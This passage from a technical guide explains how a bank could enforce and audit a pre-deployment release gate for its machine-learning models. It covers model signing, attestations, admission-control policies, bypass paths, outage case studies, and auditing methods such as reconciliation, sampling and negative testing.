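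Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, which has "alternative controls" instead. Google doesn't describe these controls, although they are probably the part of BAB most relevant to a release gate for models. The default policy covers where code and settings came from and includes nothing about evaluation scores. If the bank copied BAB, it would have to add the gate's result to the policy.

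### Starting in monitoring mode

A platform that refuses any model that lacks proof could cause an outage on its first day, because none of the bank's existing models would have any. Binary Authorization, the related product Google sells to cloud customers, has a dry-run mode for this reason. It lets every deployment through but logs the ones it would have blocked.

Google began this way too. In November 2025, Lees and Chuvakin wrote that monitoring had revealed existing problems but left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, which have no old releases for the policy to block, Google now typically enforces the policy after only a brief period of monitoring to check the rules. Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to start in dry-run mode.

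The bank can also use the dry run to look for bypass paths. Suppose the log lists 30 deployments in two weeks that the platform would have refused, and 24 of them came from pipelines that run the gate but don't yet issue proof. The bank can repair those pipelines. If the other six have no gate record, each is either exempt or a bypass.

Lees and Chuvakin recommend first enforcing a rule that production software must come from a trusted build system, then adding other checks later. They also recommend applying policies to a whole part of the organization, because a policy limited to named systems won't cover systems created later.

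### Signing a model

The proof depends on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce a signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let somebody combine approved weights with the wrong tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this. The signer lists the hash of every file, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model's files don't change.

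Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, a tool that checks these signatures in Kubernetes. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. An administrator records where the model and its signature are, and whose signature to accept. An engineer adds a label to the Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. When Kubernetes creates the Pod, the operator inserts an extra container that runs first and checks the model. If the check fails, the model server does not start.

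Checking a model while Kubernetes is deciding whether to create the Pod can take too long, so it is more practical to check it inside the Pod. Reading a 140 GB model at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, while the payments company Block, which runs its own admission check on container images, allows ten seconds for the whole decision. Sigstore is exploring ways to package models so that Kubernetes can check a signed list of hashes without first downloading the files.

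The operator leaves a gap between checking the files and loading them. If somebody overwrites a file in shared storage during that gap, the server loads unverified weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model just before loading it into memory. The bank could also give each Pod its own copy of the files and make that copy read-only before the check begins.

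These tools are still young. Sigstore introduced the operator as alpha software, and Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists it among features that the company doesn't recommend for production. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) give their impression, without a count, that people "almost never" sign and verify AI models.

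Ayushi and Sharma also list quantized models and models with merged adapters among the cases where verification still breaks. For a quantized model, this failure is useful. The model is a different file from its parent and needs its own gate record under the bank's scope table, so the platform should refuse it until it has one. If a server instead quantizes weights as it loads them, the file still matches its signature, but the server runs on weights that the gate may never have tested. The gate therefore has to run its tests with the same loading settings as production.

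### Why a signature isn't enough

A signature identifies who signed a model, but the model may not have passed the gate. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. Following this good advice means the bank's training program signs each model before the gate tests it. If version 6 then fails the gate, its signature remains valid, and a platform that checks only signatures will load it.

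The platform also needs an attestation, a signed statement about the model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim it can contain: that the model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some other property, such as a benchmark score. A gate result is the third kind. The signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't make it true. If a signer's claims turn out to be false, the bank can stop trusting that signer.

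SLSA, an open specification for securing the software supply chain, has a ready-made format for recording that something passed a policy. The bank could use its main fields like this:

| Field | Entry for the bank's model | When the platform should refuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the model's signed file list | The files on the server don't match |
| Verifier | The release gate | The signer has no authority to sign for the gate |
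| Policy | Address and hash of the gate's conditions | The bank has withdrawn those conditions |
| Time verified | 3 December 2026, 14:10 UTC | The result is older than the bank allows |
| Result | PASSED | The result is FAILED |
| Verified levels | "BANK_FULL_EVALUATION" | The release needs more tests than the gate ran |

A model that failed the gate can still have a valid attestation, with "FAILED" in its result field. A platform that checks only for a signed attestation would accept that model.

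The signer matters as well. SLSA requires users to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier. The bank might trust its training program to sign a statement about how it made a model, but the bank shouldn't accept that program's signature on a gate result.

Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a production system that makes the same distinction for container images. The system checks signed details such as the build system and the code branch. Its tests require it to refuse an image that has a signature from a trusted key but the wrong build system in its details.

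The bank can start more simply, with a signing identity that only the gate can use and that it uses to sign a model only after the model passes. The signature then proves that the model passed. The Sigstore operator already checks the signer's identity, so the bank wouldn't need a separate attestation. But the signature alone wouldn't record which tests the gate ran, and the bank would need another way to make an old approval expire.

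Expiry needs care in either case. If the bank tightens the gate's conditions at noon and the platform immediately rejects all earlier results, a server that crashes at 12:05 can't restart with the model it was serving. Unless the change responds to a serious fault, the bank could accept the old results for another seven days while the gate retests the live models and the standby.

Anyone who can use the gate's signing key can approve any model, so the key belongs on the bank's map of paths to production. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates that last only long enough to sign one model, so there is no permanent key to steal. Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, so an auditor can compare the log with the gate's runs and investigate any signature without a matching run. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the deployment policy, the list of accepted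 signers and the attestations in three separate cloud projects, so different people can control each one.

### Azure Policy's three effects

A platform can also use a list of approved models, which is easier to set up but gives weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Audit and manage Azure Machine Learning* lists a built-in policy, still in preview, that restricts which registry models people may deploy. An administrator chooses one of the policy's three effects.

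| Effect | What happens when someone deploys an unapproved model |
|---|---|
| Audit | Azure allows the deployment and records a warning |
| Deny | Azure refuses the deployment with an error |
| Disabled | Azure doesn't apply the policy |

Microsoft explains that administrators using the similar policy in its Foundry portal list approved publishers and model IDs, which can include the version number. A new assignment takes at least 15 minutes to take effect, so if an unapproved model goes through five minutes after the bank assigns the policy, that doesn't show that the policy is faulty. The compliance dashboard may take up to 24 hours to show a violation.

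A person with the right role can add a model to the list without running the gate, just as they can with a registry's approval status, so only the gate's service should be able to edit the list. Until the bank restricts editing this way, the auditor should match every listed model to a gate record. Approving a publisher is broader than approving a specific version, so the auditor should also check whether untested models from a listed publisher can be loaded.

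### What these checks miss

A start-up check doesn't cover models or adapters loaded later, because the server has already passed and runtime loading doesn't create a new Pod. The bank therefore has to turn off runtime loading or restrict it to the deployment service, which must check the attestation first. BAB's daily check has a similar limit, because it compares jobs with their policies and may not detect new weights in a running job.

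BAB's review covers settings supplied at deployment, but not prompts and flags that an application rereads while it runs. The simplest fix is to include the prompt and settings in the model's signed bundle and load them only at start-up.

For settings that have to change faster, the application can require an attestation for each new configuration and keep using the previous one if the attestation is missing, as Cloudflare's servers do when they can't read a new file. If there is no previous configuration, the bank has to decide in advance whether the application should run without one, which is reasonable if the missing setting is a greeting but not if it is a privacy filter.

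Exemptions can remove whole groups of servers from the check. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a checker that by default covers only namespaces with a particular label. If a team creates a namespace without the label, the checker does not cover it. An administrator can reverse the default so that the checker covers every namespace except those with an exclusion label, but the bank then has to limit who can add that label.

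The Model Validation Operator has the same weakness, because it checks a Pod only if it has the operator's label when Kubernetes creates it. An engineer could avoid the check by leaving out the line that adds the label. The bank needs a second rule that blocks any model server without the label.

According to Google Cloud, an administrator can exempt every version of a container image by ending the image's name with an asterisk, or one exact version by using its digest. If the bank needs an exemption, it should use the digest, because the asterisk also exempts future versions.

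The checker may also be unavailable when a server starts. Google Cloud lets operators of its on-premises clusters decide whether containers may start when the cluster can't reach Binary Authorization. If the bank lets them start, which is called failing open, anyone who can disrupt the connection can bypass the gate. The bank should refuse to start new customer-facing servers during an outage, and use the emergency procedure if it can't wait. Where it has to fail open, it should record each server that started without a check and examine it as soon as the checker recovers. Block's system can fail open for system namespaces and alerts staff when it does.

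A policy left in monitoring mode is the easiest gap to overlook. It appears in the list of policies and produces logs, but it doesn't block anything. In Google's product, the auditor should look for DRYRUN_AUDIT_LOG_ONLY, which Google Cloud's *Enable dry-run mode* tells administrators to set for a trial. The Azure equivalent is "Audit". The bank should give each trial an end date and add the enforcement mode to its daily check of live settings.

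### Blocked releases and a single checker

Admission control will sometimes block a good release. For example, Azure's model IDs are case-sensitive, so a capitalization error in the approved list can block an approved model. During an incident, this could delay a fix that customers need.

Block tries to limit these delays by separating permanent errors, such as an invalid signature, from temporary ones, such as a network timeout. It stores permanent errors for up to an hour to avoid repeating the same check, while engineers can retry temporary ones immediately. But Block counts a missing signature as permanent. If an engineer deploys an image a minute before the build system finishes signing it, the stored error could keep blocking the image after it is signed. The bank can avoid this by starting a deployment only after the attestation is in place, or by storing missing-signature errors for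 only a few seconds.

Block stores results by image name, so a stored approval could cover a new image if somebody moves the tag. If the bank copies this design, it should convert each tag to a digest before the check and run exactly that digest.

Every release also depends on the checker working. Block extended its existing admission controller, partly because a second one would have added new ways for the cluster to fail. The controller checks a Pod's images in parallel, and Kubernetes rejects the Pod if the controller takes longer than ten seconds to respond.

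A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a central checker that applies policies and quotas to requests for Google's services. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only on a certain kind of policy data. A policy change with blank fields then spread worldwide within seconds, and the checker crashed in every region. Google's planned repairs, reproduced by the ticketing software company Ventrata, include making Service Control fail open.

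Before copying that last repair, the bank should consider how the two checkers differ. Service Control checks requests as they arrive, so when it fails closed, customers lose service at once. An admission check runs only when a server starts, so servers that are already running keep answering requests. If each of the bank's eight servers crashes about once a month, the chance of losing at least one during a one-hour checker outage is about 1%, and the other seven would still be working. The bank can therefore usually tolerate refusing new servers for an hour, unless traffic is rising quickly.

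Google's outage is also a good reason to release changes to the checker's policy gradually. The bank could apply a new policy to one server for a day before applying it to the rest, and have the checker reject any policy with blank fields.

### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

To enforce the gate, the bank would replace some manual work with programs, which can have faults of their own. Such a fault caused an outage at Cloudflare while the company was making its changes safer. After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare began automating risky manual steps, including the removal of customers' address blocks from a service that lets them use their own internet addresses on its network.

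Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers wrote a program to regularly find and remove blocks awaiting deletion. The program's request included the parameter "pending_delete" without a value, so the server treated the parameter as absent and returned every block. The program then started deleting all of them, along with related settings.

The program began deleting at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks (25%), which made some customers' services unreachable. The deletions happened one after another, so the engineer could stop them before they reached every customer.

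Repairs took much longer. Many customers could restore their own addresses from Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, and engineers didn't finish restoring those until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline from first impact to full recovery covers 5 hours and 7 minutes.

The code had passed review and initial testing, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and didn't cover a program changing customers' data on its own. The test data were also not realistic enough to reveal the fault. Cloudflare was already building staged releases and better checks for this system, but it deployed the new program before those were ready.

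The outage is weak evidence that manual work is safer. Cloudflare was replacing the manual process because it considered manual changes risky so close to production, and it hasn't published how often people made mistakes with it. The outage does show how far one mistake can spread when a program has permission to change every customer's settings.

The bank could easily make a similar mistake if it writes a program that shuts down models whose gate results have expired. A blank filter could make the program select all 12 live models and turn off the whole service. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too quickly or affect too much at once. The bank could limit its program to one model per run and require a person to approve anything larger. It should set that limit before giving the program permission to shut anything down.

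## Testing that the gate covers every path

Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the bank's change tickets at random and finds a gate record for every one. This is no evidence that the bank has no bypasses, because an engineer who copies a model file onto a server may never open a ticket, and even a sample of 600 tickets would miss that change. The gate's own log has the same problem, because it records only the changes that went through the gate.

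*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), warns auditors of US public companies about this mistake. It says that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can instead sample later payments, since the company still has to pay its suppliers. The bank can likewise sample the record of what its servers loaded.

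In auditing, a population is the set of items that the auditor samples from and wants to draw a conclusion about, according to the definition quoted in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. An auditor who samples tickets to learn about production changes is sampling from one set and drawing a conclusion about another.

### Where the list should come from

In *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, Sathyanarayanan (2023) warns that testing only a list from the ticketing system may not be enough. Such a list can omit changes that reached production and include others that didn't. Sathyanarayanan tells auditors to find the best source for a complete list of production changes, though the right source depends on the company's tools.

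The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *IT Change Management* recommends monitoring production for changes, reconciling them with approvals and reporting any that nobody authorized. But in the guide's sample audit programme, the instruction is only to "select a sample of changes", with no source specified. An auditor who followed the programme alone could easily sample from tickets and miss changes that never had one.

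The guide also suggests comparing the number of changes made in production with the number authorized, and investigating any difference. This check is quick but can miss bypasses. If the bank authorized 412 changes, cancelled ten of them and made ten others without authorization, both totals would be 412, so the auditor has to match each production change to its authorization.

The bank's list needs at least one production source for each input on the map of paths. The servers' logs cover weights and adapters, and the histories of the configuration store and flag console cover prompts, filters, routing and flags. A release to eight servers counts as one change, dated from when the first server responds to a customer.

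Files' last-modified dates are a poor substitute for these logs. In *System generated listing of changes from Production Servers for SOX testing*, a forum post about audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, an employee wrote that these dates no longer satisfied the company's audit firm. The post doesn't give the firm's reason, but a file keeps only its latest modification date, so five changes in a quarter would look like one.

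The bank can't list changes inside a supplier's systems. *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal information systems, suggests using a report by the supplier's auditor. A "type 1" report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also covers how well they worked over a period, so the bank needs type 2. It should also check whether the report covers changes to models and whether it leaves out companies the supplier relies on.

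### Proving that the list is complete

Even professional auditors often get this step wrong. When the PCAOB inspected 59 audits by the accounting firm EY in 2023, it found significant deficiencies in 22. One of the most common was inadequate testing of controls over the accuracy and completeness of data that the client's other controls relied on. The American Accounting Association's *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?* summarizes a study of inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, which found that IT-related deficiencies persisted at both large and small firms. Results may be better now, since the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a remarkable overall improvement at the four largest firms between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles.

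The auditor should begin with the query that produced the list of changes. In the help page *Population 4*, Richards asks companies preparing for an audit to supply the query or screenshots along with the list. The auditor can then check whether the query covered every region and kind of change, and whether the export stopped at a row limit, as a list of exactly 1,000 changes would suggest.

Hashes allow a stronger check. If each record contains the hash of the served state before and after the change, each record's "before" hash should match the previous record's "after" hash. If change 211 ends with hash A and change 212 starts from hash B, somebody made an unrecorded change in between. This check can miss a change that somebody made and fully reversed between two records.

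The auditor can also compare two sources to estimate how many changes both missed. Suppose the servers' logs contain 404 of the quarter's changes, the storage and configuration logs contain 398, and 390 appear in both, for a combined total of 412. The servers' logs contain 390 of the 398 changes in the other logs, or 98%. If they contain the same share of all changes, the true total would be 404 ÷ 0.98, or about 412, and the combined list would be missing almost none.

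That estimate assumes the two sources miss changes independently. If the bank forgot to turn on logging in an old cluster, changes there would be missing from both sources, and the estimate would still look excellent. The auditor therefore has to compare the clusters in the logs with those that appear in network traffic and cloud bills.

### Matching the bank's 412 changes

Once the list is complete, a program can look for a gate record for each change. A record matches only if it meets three conditions:

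1. The hash of everything the gate tested, including the prompt and settings, equals the hash of what the servers used.
2. The gate passed it before the first customer got it.
3. The pass was still valid and included the tests that the scope table requires for that kind of change.

The second condition depends on accurate clocks and consistent time zones. Suppose the flag console uses British Summer Time, an hour ahead of UTC, and the gate uses UTC. A change logged in the console at 14:20 went live at 13:20 UTC. If the gate passed it at 13:50 UTC, a program that ignored time zones would place the test half an hour before the release instead of half an hour after.

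A matching record can also be worthless if somebody weakened the gate. Sathyanarayanan describes the same problem in code review, where an engineer who can edit the rules could set the number of required reviewers to zero and merge a change alone. The bank's auditor should list every change to the gate's conditions during the quarter. If somebody lowered the pass mark at 15:00 and restored it at 16:00, the auditor should recheck any pass in that hour.

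Suppose the bank made 412 changes between July and September, and the program finds matching records for 396. The auditor investigates the other 16.

| Kind of change | Number | What the auditor found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency release | 9 | Eight meet the written conditions for an emergency; one has no incident | 8 exempt, 1 bypass |
| Flag change | 4 | The flag console isn't connected to the gate | 4 bypasses |
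| Rollback | 2 | One restored the tested standby, whose gate record was in a separate log; the other combined May's weights with the current prompt, and nobody declared an emergency | 1 passed, 1 bypass |
| Unexplained | 1 | A service account replaced an adapter at 02:40 on a Sunday | 1 bypass |

The final count is 397 changes that passed the gate, eight exempt changes and seven bypasses. The auditor should fix the matching program so that it reads the standby's log.

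Seven bypasses are 1.7% of all changes, but if the bank made only four flag changes that quarter, the gate covered none of them. The auditor should therefore report results for each path as well as the total, because good coverage on a busy path can hide a complete lack of coverage on a rarely used one.

The unexplained change is the most urgent because it could be an attack. The auditor should ask the security team to preserve the adapter file and login records before anyone cleans up. If an engineer suggests that it was "probably the retraining job", the auditor should treat that as a lead to check. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, asking people is never enough on its own to show that a control works.

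Missing evidence also counts against the gate. If a server failed to log a hash for one of the changes, the auditor can't match that change but shouldn't drop it from the list. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors ordinarily treat an item they can't test as a deviation.

### What a sample can show

If nobody can match every change, the auditor can take a random sample from the complete production list. Suppose the true share of changes without a valid gate record is p. The chance that a sample of n changes contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

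p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor samples 25 changes and finds no exceptions, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 11.3%. If the true rate were that high, only one such sample in 20 would contain no exceptions, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. If a sample of 60 changes has no exceptions, the bound falls to about 4.9%.

| Sample with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the exception rate | Equivalent in 412 changes |
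|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 46 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4 |

The formula assumes a very large population, so the true bounds for 412 changes are lower, especially for large samples. A clean sample of about 185 changes would bring the bound down to 1%, but that is almost half the list.

The figure for 60 agrees with an example in PCAOB's sampling standard. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, finding no deviations in 60 items may be good enough, but finding two or more may not be. One deviation in 60 raises the upper bound to about 7.7%.

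A tolerable rate of 5% makes some sense in a financial audit, where a missing approval doesn't necessarily mean the payment was wrong. It is harder to defend for a release gate, because one ungated model can serve every customer for weeks, and a 5% rate would allow 20 ungated changes a quarter.

Random samples also often miss rare events. With seven bypasses among 412 changes, a sample of 25 has about a 64% chance of containing none, and a sample of 60 has about a 33% chance. The sample of 60 would include the unexplained adapter 15% of the time.

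Sampling has the same problem in small populations. For a weekly control, GAO suggests testing five to nine of the year's 52 items. If one of the 52 releases skipped the gate, a random sample of nine would miss it 83% of the time. GAO intends these sample sizes to be used alongside other evidence to judge whether a control generally works, which is easier than finding a single bypass.

GAO also notes that automated tools can test every item in a population. Matching hashes and times is easy to automate, so the bank should do it for all 412 changes. Sampling is more useful for checks that people do by hand. The auditor could pick 60 of the matched changes, open each gate record, and check that the tests really ran and that the approver had the authority to approve. The auditor should sample each path separately so that the 60 don't all come from the weekly model release.

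### What snapshots miss

Some companies periodically record the state of production and compare each snapshot with the approved version. If a change goes live at a random time and stays live for six hours, a daily snapshot has a 25% chance of catching it.

| Time live | Daily snapshot | Snapshot every 6 hours | Hourly snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 2.8% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 4.2% | 17% | 100% |
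| 6 hours | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was live for 16 hours, so a daily snapshot would have had about a one in three chance of missing it. A daily re-check of running servers would have the same chance of missing such an update, even on a platform that enforces the gate.

Real changes don't begin at random times. If the bank takes its snapshot at 03:00 and an engineer tries out a prompt from 10:00 to 16:00, the chance of catching it is zero, however often the engineer does this. Taking the snapshot at an unpredictable time each day would restore the 25% chance. It would also make it harder to hide a change by timing it to avoid the snapshot.

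Lists of users have the same weakness, as Sathyanarayanan points out, so the auditor should also read the log of users added and removed during the period.

Snapshots are still worth taking because they don't depend on change logs. If a snapshot contains a hash that isn't on the production list, the auditor has found a gap in the list as well as a possible bypass.

### Sending a marked file down each path

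Reconciliation covers only the paths that people have used. To check whether an unused path is open, the auditor can run a negative test, which tries something the gate should stop. The auditor sends a harmless, marked artifact down each path on the map and records whether the system refuses it, allows it with an alert, or allows it without one.

This kind of test gives stronger evidence than reading a policy. PCAOB's standard on controls ranks four kinds of test from the least evidence they usually give to the most: asking people, watching them work, reading documents and performing the control again. GAO's manual lists related techniques, including a test facility built into a company's software that processes the auditor's invented data the same way as live data. Neither document describes sending an unapproved model to a server, but the idea is similar.

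The artifact needs a new hash, but its behaviour must not change. For a model, the auditor can copy the approved version and change one word in its description file. The gate must include that file in the hash, or the hash will stay the same and the server will correctly treat the model as approved. For an adapter, the auditor can set all the weights to zero, so that the base model's answers stay the same.

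Prompts are harder, because any new wording might change an answer. The auditor can limit the altered prompt to an invented customer's account. This also works for flags and filters if the bank can apply them to a single account. If it can't, the auditor should test them only on a copy of the system.

Each artifact should have a random identifier, because an employee who saw an alert for a file called "audit-test" might ignore it. The head of security should keep the list of identifiers.

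### Permission and procedure

The auditor needs written permission for the test from the owner of the serving system and the head of security. The permission should name the paths, accounts, servers and dates, and a person who can stop the test at any time. If a path runs through a supplier's systems, the supplier has to agree too. Without permission, the auditor would be attempting the kind of unauthorized change that the gate exists to prevent.

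For each path, the test could go like this:

1. Send an approved artifact from the same account and confirm that it loads.
2. Send the marked artifact.
3. Do whatever normally makes the server read it, such as restarting a server that loads models only at start-up.
4. Read the hash of what the server actually loaded.
5. Record the result, the time until any alert and what the person who received it did.
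6. Remove the artifact, confirm that the server has returned to the original hash, and save the test's log entries.

The first step keeps the auditor from mistaking an unrelated failure for evidence that the gate works. A marked file might fail to load because the auditor mistyped a folder name or used an expired login. If the bank has closed a path completely, the approved artifact will also fail, so the auditor has to read the error message and confirm that the intended rule caused the refusal.

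Without the third step, an auditor testing a Triton server in its default mode might record a refusal just because the server hadn't restarted yet.

The bank's four paths outside the original gate might give these results after some repairs.

| Path | Marked artifact | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer → model storage → serving system | Copied model | Refused at loading, because it had no gate record | The check worked on this server |
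| Prompt editor → configuration store → serving system | Prompt for one invented customer | Allowed silently | An open bypass path |
| On-call engineer → deployment service, by override | Copied model | Allowed, with an alert after two minutes | The alert worked; the bank still has to show that someone responds |
| On-call engineer → management interface | Adapter with zero weights | Connection failed | Inconclusive, because an approved adapter failed too |

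An alert is much better than no alert, but the artifact still reached production. If the employee on duty took 40 minutes to open the alert, the reply model would have written 800 drafts at its usual rate.

The tests also check the bank's production list. The auditor knows when each artifact reached a server, so the next reconciliation should show those changes as unmatched. If one is missing, the list is incomplete, and the auditor should recheck the earlier results that relied on it.

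### A test copy may differ from production

Testing is safer if it starts on a copy of the system that serves no customers. IIA's guide recommends keeping a company's environments as similar as possible in hardware, software versions and patches. Environments that match in all these respects can still enforce the gate differently.

Suppose the bank's platform refuses unapproved models in the test copy, but the same policy is still in monitoring mode in production. The marked file would fail to load in the test copy but load in production. The opposite can happen if developers have wider permissions in the test copy than on live servers.

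After each test, the auditor should compare the settings that decided the result in the copy with those in production. These include the enforcement mode, the exemptions, the labels that determine which servers the policy covers, and the permissions of the account used for the test. If any of these differ, the result applies only to the copy.

For the most dangerous paths, the auditor should repeat the test in production after it has worked safely in the copy. The bank can take one server out of customer traffic, run the test there and restore the approved version before returning the server to service. This reduces the risk, but even a harmless file could trigger an unknown fault in shared software. The team should agree in advance on when to stop the test.

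Each test result covers one server, one kind of artifact and one date. Testing every combination of four paths, three kinds of artifact and two regions could require 24 tests, although some combinations may be impossible. PCAOB's standard also advises auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable. The bank could run a fixed set of tests automatically after each change to the platform and let the auditor add a few unannounced ones.

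### Rating an open path

GAO distinguishes three kinds of deficiency, each needing a different repair. A design deficiency means that a necessary control is missing or couldn't achieve its purpose even if it worked as designed. The bank's flag console has this problem because nobody connected it to the gate. An implementation deficiency means that a well-designed control wasn't set up as designed, as when somebody leaves a policy in monitoring mode. An operating deficiency means that a control is set up but doesn't work consistently, as when servers sometimes start without being checked.

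Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large the error could be. It doesn't depend on the kind of deficiency or on whether an error has already happened. The standard concerns financial statements, but the same reasoning works for a release gate.

An open path that nobody has used can therefore deserve a high rating. Suppose any of 30 engineers could replace the reply model without an alert. The lack of past use is some evidence of their habits, but an engineer facing a deadline or someone with a stolen account could use the path tomorrow. A low rating would be reasonable for a path that could change only the colour of an internal dashboard, even if people used it every day.

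A path that people have used without harm needs a similar judgement. By the same formula as before, fifty prompt edits without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of up to 5.8% per edit, assuming that someone would have noticed a fault. The next edit may also be much riskier than the previous fifty. Past use shows that people have a reason to use the path, which should raise the estimate of how likely they are to use it again.

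If a change deployed through the path harmed customers, the bank has to correct the harm as well as close the path. The harm is also evidence that the bank's other safeguards are inadequate, so the auditor should find out which ones were supposed to catch the change and why they failed.

IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, the institute's current guide to ratings, requires auditors to consider both likelihood and impact. In its example definitions, a high finding exposes the organization to an unacceptable risk, a medium one is a moderate exposure or a gap that could become high, and a low one is a minor issue with minimal impact. In one of its examples, to save time, employees often skip a check that compares purchase orders, delivery records and invoices. The guide rates this as high because it could lead to substantial losses, and mentions no loss that had already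 occurred.

The bank can adapt these definitions to its gate before the audit begins, so that nobody chooses them to fit the results. It could rate a path high if one person can use it to change what all customers get and if the bank probably wouldn't notice within an hour. The IIA's *Determining Results of Internal Audit Services* (2025) introduces an optional tool for rating findings, but the bank still has to decide what risk it can accept.

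Several smaller problems can also add up to a serious one. An open path to model storage might deserve a medium rating if the bank logs every write and responds quickly. But if another finding is that somebody turned off those logs in June, the two together may deserve a high rating. The PCAOB's standard requires auditors to consider such combinations.

"Material weakness" and "significant deficiency" are terms from audits of financial reporting. Fieldguide, an audit software company, describes a significant deficiency as less severe than a material weakness but important enough for the attention of the people who oversee a company's financial reporting. The auditor shouldn't use these labels for a chatbot that quotes the wrong fee, but they could apply if an ungated model estimates loan losses for the bank's accounts. An external auditor would then have to report any material weakness in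 writing to management and the audit committee.

### Look-back work and compensating controls

When an auditor finds an open path, the bank needs to know who has already used it. The review should go back to the date the path opened, which may be long before the quarter under audit. Permission histories can help find that date.

Suppose the service account that replaced the adapter has had write access for 14 months, but the bank keeps its storage logs for only 12. The auditor can list every change the account made in the last 12 months and check each one against the gate records, but can't tell what the account changed in the first two. The finding should state this gap, because "no other changes found" would suggest that the auditor had checked all 14 months.

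The bank should then run the gate on each ungated version it still has, with the prompt and settings that customers got at the time. If the adapter was live for nine hours, the model wrote about 10,800 drafts with it. A pass would be good evidence that those drafts had no serious fault of the kinds the gate tests for. The release would still be a bypass, because the test came too late to protect anyone. If the adapter file is gone, the bank will have to examine the drafts instead.

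Management may argue that another safeguard, which auditors call a compensating control, makes up for the open path. GAO requires evidence that this control is well designed, in place and working. PCAOB's standard also requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters.

Suppose the bank's managers say that employees read every draft before sending it. The auditor could put a wrong overdraft fee into 40 drafts for invented customers and count how many the employees correct. If they correct 26, their review would let 35% of such errors through. The review reduces the harm from a bad model but is a weak reason to leave the path open.

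A daily snapshot has the same limitation if a serious change can cause damage within an hour. An automatic alert that stops an unapproved model within five minutes could be a much better compensating control, provided the negative test triggered it. Even if such a control justifies a lower rating, the auditor should report the deviation, as GAO's manual requires.

### Wording the finding

GAO divides a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. The criteria are the rules that should have applied, and the condition is what the auditor found. The bank's auditor might write up the four flag changes as follows.

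| Element | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The scope table in force from 1 June 2026 requires tests before any flag change that could alter customers' answers. |
| Condition | Employees made four such changes between 1 July and 30 September 2026. None has a gate record. On 6 October, a marked flag change for an invented customer went live without an alert. |
| Cause | Nobody connected the flag console to the gate. Eleven employees can change flags there alone. |
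| Effect | Customers received drafts from four untested combinations. Three passed the gate afterwards. The fourth was live for three hours on 12 August, and 90 of its 3,600 drafts quoted the wrong overdraft fee. |
| Rating | High. One employee can change what all customers get, and the bank found the wrong fees only during this audit. |

A reader can check every claim in this wording. "Controls over feature flags need strengthening" would be true but give management little idea of what to repair. "Four changes bypassed the gate with limited impact" would be worse because it omits that the path is still open.

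Before issuing the report, the auditor should agree on the facts and the cause with the people who run the console. They might know, for example, that someone disconnected the console during an incident in May and forgot to reconnect it. The fix would then need to include a check for disconnected gates. The IIA's guide recommends trying to resolve any dispute over the rating before the final report.

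The overall conclusion has to be consistent with the individual findings. In the guide's example about IT changes, the conclusion for an audit with one high finding and two low ones is "Needs improvement". The basic process was in place, but inadequate testing had caused a major incident. The bank's auditor could reach the same conclusion and explain that the gate works for model releases but doesn't cover flags.

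Before closing the finding, the auditor should send another marked flag change through the console. A screenshot of the new setting isn't enough, because the change could still get through with the connection in place. The auditor can close the finding once the console rejects the marked change and accepts an approved one, and does both in every region that serves customers.
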